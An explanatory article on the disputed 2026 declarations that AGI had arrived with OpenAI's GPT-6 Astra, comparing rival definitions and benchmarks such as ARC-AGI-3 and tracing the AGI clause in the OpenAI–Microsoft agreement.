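# Declaring that AGI has arrived: consequences for policy thresholds, risk and public communication

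## What AGI means, and who says it has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive work, though researchers dispute the exact definition. According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the term began in technical papers and has since "steered trillions of dollars in investment" while its meaning has shifted.

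In September 2026, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI was here. Both were talking about GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, and neither offered a test that others could use to check the claim. The consequences of such a statement depend on what "AGI" means, exactly what each of them said, and whether any institution had agreed to act on it.

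### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant machines that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to the researcher Ben Goertzel as the title for a book of essays. *Artificial General Intelligence* was published in 2007, and the term became established.

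For Goertzel's circle, the term AGI was something of a protest. AI research had a lean decade in the 1990s, and Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked then about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". These researchers expected machines to go straight past human ability to artificial superintelligence (ASI), and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

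The best-known commercial definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) quotes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is demanding, because it excludes a model that answers hard questions but needs a person to direct each step, as well as a model that only equals people. It is also odd, because it counts only paid work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to this criterion in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Johnson argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. If Johnson is right, the same model could qualify as AGI in one economy but not in another.

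OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked in reply which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. This definition and the Charter's do not cover the same systems, and journalists covering Astra's launch confused the two or changed their wording. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributed the "generally smarter" wording to the Charter. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, wrote that the company's definition requires "all" economically valuable work, where the Charter has "most". Someone who read only one of these reports would come away with a different idea of what OpenAI had promised to build.

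Other companies adopted the term, usually without defining it clearly. Fortune (2025) reported that by August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had told reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI, Mark Zuckerberg had committed Meta to building "full general intelligence", and Elon Musk had founded xAI to build AGI and said it might come in 2025 or 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, disliked the term.

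### Generality and level

Much of the confusion about AGI comes from treating generality and level as one quantity. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level is how well it does each of them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, so it has a high level and almost no generality. The first large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would attempt almost any task a user could put into words but could barely write coherently, so their generality was high and their level was low.

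In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to capture both in a single formula. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it by adding up the agent's expected score in every computable environment, with more weight on the simpler ones. The sum cannot be computed in practice. A single number can also mislead, because an agent can raise its total by coping with more environments or by doing better in those it already handles, and readers cannot tell which from the total alone.

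The oldest serious claim that AGI is already here depends on generality being enough on its own. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that the language models of the time qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas explained the reasoning again to Musser after Astra's launch. A language model trains on one narrow task, predicting the next word of a text. To do that well, it has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world the text describes. In this view, language is therefore an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can attempt an open-ended set of others.

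But people do not work this way. Brain damage can take away a person's speech and leave mathematics, chess and music intact, so in humans language looks like one faculty among several. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models do not separate linguistic and reasoning abilities so cleanly. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a different objection. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than today's models and would learn better than people do from much less reading. This adds a third requirement, efficient learning, which is in neither of OpenAI's definitions.

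Both of OpenAI's definitions do require a certain level of ability, since they describe AGI as outperforming people or being smarter than them. So Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in 2023 and Brockman in 2026 were using the same name for different events, and their dates don't conflict. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now speak of AGI mean what he would call superintelligence, and that others are really asking whether a machine is conscious.

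### Claims of arrival before September 2026

Executives had been making tentative claims of AGI for some time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* recounts that he took this back a few days later, saying, "I meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one." He conceded that actual AGI would need many medium-sized breakthroughs. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 he told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can follow.

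Huang made a first declaration in March 2026 on Lex Fridman's podcast, and unusually, it came with a criterion. Fridman asked whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and whether that might happen within five years (Fortune, 2026). Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI", though Field noted that he then seemed to soften the claim (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’*). He thought an AI could run a billion-dollar company but not Nvidia (TechSpot, 2026). Fridman's criterion covers only a small part of what people do, but it makes the March declaration checkable in principle, unlike the one that followed in September.

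Brockman had earlier been more cautious. *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* records him describing the models as smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world". That missing connection helps explain why Astra impressed him so much.

### What Altman, Brockman and Huang said

On 1 September, two days before Astra's launch, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reported. He was speaking on the first episode of a new podcast, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he replied that it would have no significance, and that people at OpenAI spoke instead of a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". But in the same conversation he allowed that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports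 that, at a preview for important customers, he predicted that Astra would be the first model to invent new things that matter, and called this "a very AGI-like thing".

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its headline ability was "computer use", meaning that the model works through a screen, keyboard and mouse as an office worker does, so it can operate ordinary software without a custom connection to each program. Brockman told reporters that this ability could count as the start of the AGI era. Forlini reported him as saying that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that anyone who wished to call Astra the first AGI model could reasonably do so.

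Brockman went further when speaking for himself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) gives his words as "For me personally, I do think we're there." He also told the reporters that he would leave it "up to the reader to decide", a remark that *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) takes from the Washington Post. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he said of when future observers would date the creation of AGI, "I think it might be about this model", and that he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

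When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman did not say yes. He said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, a clause in OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes this exchange from the technology site The New Stack, takes the answer as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term, and complains that every headline would carry the closing line anyway. The Next Web observed that the launch posts on OpenAI's official X account listed benchmark results and did not use the word "AGI".

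On Sunday 6 September, Huang wrote on X, without hedging, that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built the data centre in Abilene, Texas, that houses OpenAI's campus, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The plainest claim of the week therefore came from OpenAI's supplier and shareholder, although, as The Next Web pointed out, that doesn't make it false. It is unclear how much importance Huang himself gives the milestone. On an earnings call for the quarter ending in August, he had called it senseless, according to TechSpot, and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

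Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

### Three different claims

Many headlines conflated these sentences. "The AGI era" describes a period, so no single model's failure could refute it, and a speaker can believe in the era while doubting that a particular product qualifies. "We're there" expresses a personal belief, and "we" might mean OpenAI or the whole field. "This model is AGI" would be a claim about one system, which outsiders could test once they had a definition. Brockman never quite made that claim in the remarks that reporters quoted. He came closest when he said that others could reasonably call Astra the first AGI. He was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President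 Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next. Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post congratulating the makers of Astra, which does amount to a claim about that model.

Accounts differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The Next Web reported that he used OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans". The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, concluded in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither he nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman's own words favour the Society's conclusion. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing and told Stratechery that people have their own definitions of it. The launch materials did not tie the claim to the Charter either, and TechRepublic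 noted that they left out GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark for economically valuable work.

### Capability, declaration and response

A capability is something a system can do. Astra, for example, can fill in a form or lay out a circuit board in ordinary desktop software. A declaration is a public statement by someone influential that a system is AGI or that AGI has arrived. An institutional response is what a regulator, company or contracting partner then does. It usually depends on a trigger, which is a condition in a law, contract or company policy that puts a duty or right into effect when it is met.

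Any of the three can occur without the others. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proposed proof, and that Astra had then formalized and verified it. The proof had not yet been independently reviewed when the AGI Society reported this on 10 September. The stronger model was therefore not the one Brockman and Huang were talking about. Huang made his March declaration in answer to a podcast host's question, and no new model accompanied it.

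Institutions had acted on Astra before Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era. According to Fried, OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in the company's safety policy. The US government had reviewed the model before launch under a voluntary framework that, according to Constantin, explicitly excludes any role in approving releases. The European Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin once it is on the market, regardless of whether its maker calls it AGI.

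## Why one system passes some definitions of AGI and fails others

The usual argument that AGI has arrived has two premises: an AI is AGI if it outperforms a well-educated adult at cognitive tasks, and current systems do so at many of them. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reconstructed this argument from public debate between 2023 and 2025 and does not attribute it to any one person.

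Few people would dispute the empirical premise about current systems, but the definition is weak because "cognitive tasks" can mean two things. If it means whichever tasks the speaker has in mind, the conclusion follows, but AGI becomes easy to reach because the speaker can pick tasks that machines do well. If it means everything an educated adult can do with their mind, beating people at many tasks isn't enough. The argument persuades people because the phrase "well-educated adult" makes them think of the second meaning, while the evidence supports the conclusion only under the first.

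Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI by their "unit of achievement", meaning what they measure. Some measure the tasks a system does well, and others measure the jobs it could take over, the range of human mental abilities it covers, or how efficiently it learns. A system can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another, so two people can agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

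### Tasks and paid work

Astra looks strongest under definitions that count tasks. The AGI Society collected the scores that OpenAI reported for Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Very few educated adults could solve even one problem in that tier. Astra also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests work in desktop software, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. These two results are harder to interpret without human scores on the same tests, because an educated adult could do better or worse. There is also no rule for which benchmarks count, or on how many of them a system has to outperform people.

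Even on a single measure, the result depends on the success rate required. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that Astra can work alone for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but for only 70 minutes if the requirement is 80%. Few employers would accept a 50% success rate from an employee. If a definition mentions "performance" without specifying a success rate, whoever applies it has to choose one.

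Economic definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, count the paid work a system could take over. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra has no GDPval score, so it is unclear whether it meets OpenAI's definition. The indirect evidence is mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to take on staff. It also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. A San Francisco shop that an AI ran on its own lost $62,000 in its first four months, after falling behind on the rent and approving leave indiscriminately.

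None of this shows whether Astra could do most valuable work. Hiring depends on costs, habits and law as well as on what a machine can do, and one badly run shop is a single case. But the shop does illustrate the gap between tidy test tasks and messy real work, which 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

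Small changes in wording can also shift expert forecasts by decades. In the surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date by which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, is 2116, 69 years later.

Some researchers reject economic definitions altogether, because market value is a poor guide to intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A machine can also displace a worker simply because it is cheap.

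### The mental abilities of an educated adult

For Hendrycks and colleagues, a system counts as AGI if its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" are at least equal to those of an adult with a good education, and they test for this with the kinds of questions psychologists use on people. They start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results.

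"A Definition of AGI" tests systems on ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and nine out of ten for general knowledge. It scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 had. The memory tests use tasks most adults find easy, such as recalling the name of a person they met yesterday.

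Engineers can work around this weakness by giving a model a very long text that includes yesterday's conversation, or by connecting it to a search tool so that it can look facts up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as memory, partly because they become expensive and fail on work that builds up over weeks. Someone who counts tasks would credit the assistant with the task if it produced the right name, however it did so. This is one of the main differences between the two kinds of definition.

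Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with no long-term memory could reach an overall score of 90% and still be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten scores equally, arguing that a slow system can still learn, while one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. Reynolds also objects to testing only once. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first score measured something temporary.

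The complaint about testing once is the stronger of the two. Reynolds offers an illustrative set of weights taken largely from research on people, with 14% for reasoning, 7% for storing memories and 6% for speed. Applied to GPT-5's published results, they raise its total from 57% to about 64%. They also cut the penalty for having no memory from ten points to seven, although the example of the forgetful system seems to call for a larger penalty. Changing the weights cannot affect whether a system qualifies as AGI, since it needs full marks in everything to reach 100%, but it does alter how close the system appears to be.

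Astra has no published AGI score. The project's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues present the results, lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Memory may still be a weakness, since Huxiu notes that Astra invents useful notation while solving a problem and then discards it, so nothing carries over to the next one. But Huxiu observed this on only one kind of task, and Astra might score quite differently from GPT-5 on the full set of tasks.

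### Learning something new

The computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up skills it was not prepared for. He thinks it is a mistake to measure it by what a system can already do, since enough training can produce high scores on almost any familiar task. The ARC-AGI benchmarks test this efficiency with puzzles that people find easy and that are hard to solve from memory. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

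The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed. People can solve all of the games, but earlier in 2026 the best AI models could solve almost none. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

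Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test set-up and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the adapted set-up, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games, but acknowledged that this had not happened.

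Later models have confirmed the result. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and 95.8% on the older ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, also from November, is listed at 97.72% and 93.8% respectively. The same list gives GPT-6 Astra 99.95%, which suggests that the ARC-AGI-3 figures come from each model's most favourable set-up.

ARC Prize nevertheless wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it maintains that position for two reasons. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them in the standard set-up, where Astra fell well short. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise called the result impressive but no proof of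 AGI, and expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

This caution is reasonable. Although failing a test that ordinary people pass shows that a system lacks something people have, passing it shows only that this particular gap has closed, and ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a person can acquire. The test also measures only one kind of efficiency, by counting moves. Astra needed little experience of each game, but the 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. The count also leaves out training, and Joscha Bach objects that today's models have to read far more than any person.

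### Scoring the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, published a framework in June 2026 for judging definitions of AGI instead of judging systems. It is called DAF-AGI, short for Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI. Its purpose is what Aguilera Briones calls public adjudication, which means that independent evaluators could apply a definition to a system and agree on the verdict. It has five scored criteria, each rated low, partial or high:

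- **Operationalizability:** whether the definition can become a test that a system could fail.
- **Generality:** whether it requires breadth, with the range of abilities fixed before anyone sees the results.
- **Autonomy:** whether it states if a system must set its own goals, or if answering prompts is enough.
- **Reference standard:** whether it specifies whom or what the system has to match. The median adult and the leading expert are very different standards.
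- **Procedural stability:** whether the same rule gives comparable results over time.

Aguilera Briones does not combine the ratings into a total, because a total would hide the disagreements the framework is meant to expose. A separate, unscored audit covers who wrote the definition and who has authority over it. The table shows the ratings and the result of applying each kind of definition to the argument that AGI has arrived.

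| What the definition counts | Testable | General | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable | Has AGI arrived? (2024–2025 evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, given a favourable choice of tasks |
| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undetermined |
| Position on a scale of levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging AGI" |
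| Range of mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Nothing (refuses a yes-or-no answer) | Low | – | – | – | – | No verdict |

Among the kinds of definition that offer a threshold, the only one that could certify arrival received the lowest ratings. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can judge whether the arrival argument is true or false until its supporters specify a definition, a comparison group, a set of tasks and a rule for certifying success.

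These ratings are one person's opinion. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, sorted them into groups, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that no one has checked whether other evaluators would reach the same ratings. A second way of grouping the definitions gave a similar result, but Aguilera Briones devised that too. The main finding is less open to doubt than the individual ratings, because any reader can compare the definitions and see that they require different things.

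The evidence is also out of date. The "no" from definitions based on learning relied on a 24% score on ARC-AGI-2, which *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports as the best of 15,154 entries in a public contest. The winning program cost only $0.20 a task to run, according to ARC Prize, so its score was a doubtful guide to what the most expensive commercial models could do. In June 2026, the month the framework came out, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on the same benchmark. The "no" from the test of mental abilities relied on GPT-5, and no one has published a newer score. Aguilera Briones does limit each verdict to the evidence cited for it.

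The table's last row covers people who refuse to give a yes-or-no answer. Some think "intelligence" is partly a term of praise, so people who value different abilities will go on applying it differently. Others, like Sam Altman, find the AGI label useless but keep using it. If people are counting different things as AGI, they can go on disagreeing however capable the systems become. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen from 24% to over 95%, and the argument over AGI has continued. The dispute over Astra therefore doesn't show that AGI hasn't arrived, contrary to Huxiu's argument that a real arrival would have ended it.

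### Astra and the older tests

On 10 September 2026, four days after Jensen Huang's declaration, the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with many of the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The comparison found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", so Astra could not officially pass or fail.

The clearest success was ARC-AGI-3, where the Society had an independent result for Astra itself. It had no such result for several other tests, including Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. For these two, the Society's table could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra may not pass the Lovelace Test. Ben Goertzel, who has used the model, told Musser that it lacks a creative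 spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster.

The Society's list also includes tests that Astra cannot take on its own. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, which requires a robot. Whether this counts against Astra again depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they are measuring the mind rather than the body.

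The Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger model than Astra, and the Society did not credit Astra with it. A company may have several models that can each do something remarkable without having one model that can do everything.

The most demanding test in the comparison began as a bet. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Under their published terms, if AI systems can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

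On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may soon change. One task is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and within days OpenAI reported that Astra had done this for the Navier–Stokes proof. But the task covers arbitrary proofs, so one success would not complete it.

### The goalpost objection

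Supporters of the claim that AGI has arrived often reply that their critics keep changing the standard, and critics have done so before. Musser recounts that each time a program mastered something that had seemed to need human intelligence, such as chess or Go, the field redrew the line between people and machines to keep them apart.

Forrester, a consultancy, makes this complaint about Marcus in particular. Marcus co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which an educated adult is supposed to meet. But when Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus pointed to the ten tasks from the bet. Forrester argues that several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

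Forrester is right about how hard the tasks are. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, includes a breakdown of the ten tasks: four that one might expect of ordinary adults, two that need an expert, and four that would stretch the most proficient people in the world. A system that managed all the ordinary and expert tasks would complete six. To reach the required eight, it would also have to do at least two that almost no human can do. An educated adult would fail this test, so a system could fail it and still be AGI by the definition that Marcus helped to write.

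The charge that Marcus moved the goalposts is weaker. The bet dates from the end of 2024 and the definition from October 2025, so Marcus was returning to an older standard that he had published well before Astra existed. Critics can fairly ask why he supports two conflicting standards, but he did not invent a harder one after seeing the results. ARC Prize has a similar defence. It has replaced its benchmark twice as models improved, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare, but it warned about perfect scores before anyone had achieved one.

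One version of the objection doesn't depend on anyone having changed their mind. If a system can do most of an educated person's job, it seems perverse to deny that it is AGI because it can't remember yesterday's conversation or struggles with artificial puzzles. Aguilera Briones concedes that this has force. A definition can be so strict that no system would meet it until long after AI had transformed ordinary work, which would make meeting it the wrong milestone to wait for.

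The objection gives a reason to define AGI by tasks or jobs rather than mental abilities, and people who care mostly about practical effects may find it convincing. But it does not show that Astra meets such a definition. Showing that would still require evidence on paid work, which OpenAI has not published. Someone who announces that AGI has arrived and then picks the tasks that prove it has made the standard easier to meet, which changes it just as much as a critic does by adding new tasks.

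## Who decides that AGI has arrived

Anyone can announce that AGI has arrived, but for almost seven years an announcement by OpenAI could have ended some of the rights that Microsoft, its main commercial partner, held to OpenAI's technology. The agreement between the two companies is the best-documented attempt to attach consequences to AGI's arrival. The contracts are private, so most of what outsiders know comes from company announcements and leaks. Between 2019 and 2026 the companies changed who decided whether AGI had arrived, what test applied and what depended on the result, and then apparently dropped the AGI trigger.

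### When OpenAI alone could decide

In July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. Its solution was to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

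OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft covered pre-AGI technology but did not extend to AGI itself. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. OpenAI therefore believed at this stage that it could withhold a system without having to call it AGI.

By 2023 the exclusion was firmer, and OpenAI had said who would apply it. VentureBeat reported that the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", using the Charter's definition. Any such system would then be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration because it would have kept its most valuable technology to itself, and Microsoft would have gained from a late one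 because it could sell any model that fell short of AGI.

Brockman was one of those six directors. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days, and only one of the six still had a seat when the dispute ended. The board had the power to cut off Microsoft's licence, so a dispute about the company's leadership also changed who would decide whether AGI had arrived.

In December 2024 The Information, quoted by Willison, reported a much more concrete test. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The companies did not explain publicly how this test fitted with the board's power to decide.

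One advantage of a profit figure over the Charter's wording is that accountants have more practice estimating profits than measuring "most economically valuable work". But profit measures the performance of a business rather than the capability of its system, so a very general system could fail the test if competition kept its price low. The test also still required judgement, because it depended on how much OpenAI's systems were able to earn, and somebody would have had to assess that forecast.

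The test makes more sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once the technology could pay the early backers everything they were due. That pushed back the likely date and kept OpenAI tied to Microsoft for longer. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was, if anything, "more stuck with Microsoft than the reverse".

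OpenAI could still use the clause in negotiations. According to Fortune (2025), observers saw OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI as a way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too soon. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI had planned to declare AGI when it released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. These claims are second-hand, and OpenAI made no such declaration. But they show the weakness of letting an interested party decide, because OpenAI might have used excellence at programming as grounds for leaving a contract, even though it would satisfy few of the definitions researchers have proposed.

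### The expert panel and the end of the clause

On 28 October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement as OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm. OpenAI (2025) said that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would now verify the declaration. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. The table compares the two announcements.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
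|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of those rights | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI could sell access to its models for use in other software | Only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, until AGI | On any cloud |
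| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI | Not mentioned | None |

Under the October terms, declaring AGI would have changed less than before, because Microsoft would have kept access to OpenAI's models and products afterward. But Microsoft would still have lost its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods, so OpenAI still stood to benefit from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

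Two other terms reduced the conflict. Microsoft now owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, so it would still have a share in any money that OpenAI stopped paying it. Microsoft had also won the right to pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so, the size of its models was limited "prior to AGI being declared", so a declaration would also have freed Microsoft from those limits.

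The published terms between OpenAI and Microsoft tied three provisions to AGI in different ways. The revenue share was to end when the panel verified AGI, the limits on Microsoft's own models when somebody declared it, and exclusivity when it was reached, with no mention of verification or a declaration. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had rejected the claim, a reader of the announcement could not have been sure which of these terms had changed.

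The panel could reject a declaration, but the announcement also gave it no power to find that AGI existed if OpenAI had not declared it. This was enough to protect Microsoft from a premature claim, but it would not stop a developer from delaying a declaration, for instance because a law or policy attached new duties to AGI.

Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. In *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*, The Decoder complained that the companies had published no criteria, list of members or standards for the panel. Both chief executives had also disparaged the concept they were now relying on. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed self-awarded AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The Decoder added in *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* that the two men had no shared definition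 or timeline, and called AGI a "bargaining chip".

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, which Willison also quotes, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. They didn't say what the definition was or whether it still included the $100 billion test. Companies are entitled to keep commercial terms private, but many people would have taken the panel's verdict as a factual finding, with no way to check it.

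The clause mattered in practice that month. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) describes a February deal in which Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon's cloud business became the exclusive outside distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement. A verified declaration of AGI would have ended Azure's exclusivity and made such deals easier.

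On 27 April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley both read this as the end of the AGI clause. Aguilera Briones is more careful, noting that the public documents do not explain why the companies changed the terms or whether the panel still has a function. The April announcement also does not mention rights to research methods, the only rights in the October terms that might still have depended on the panel. Brockman said in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger, which suggests that nothing still depends on the panel, but no published text confirms this.

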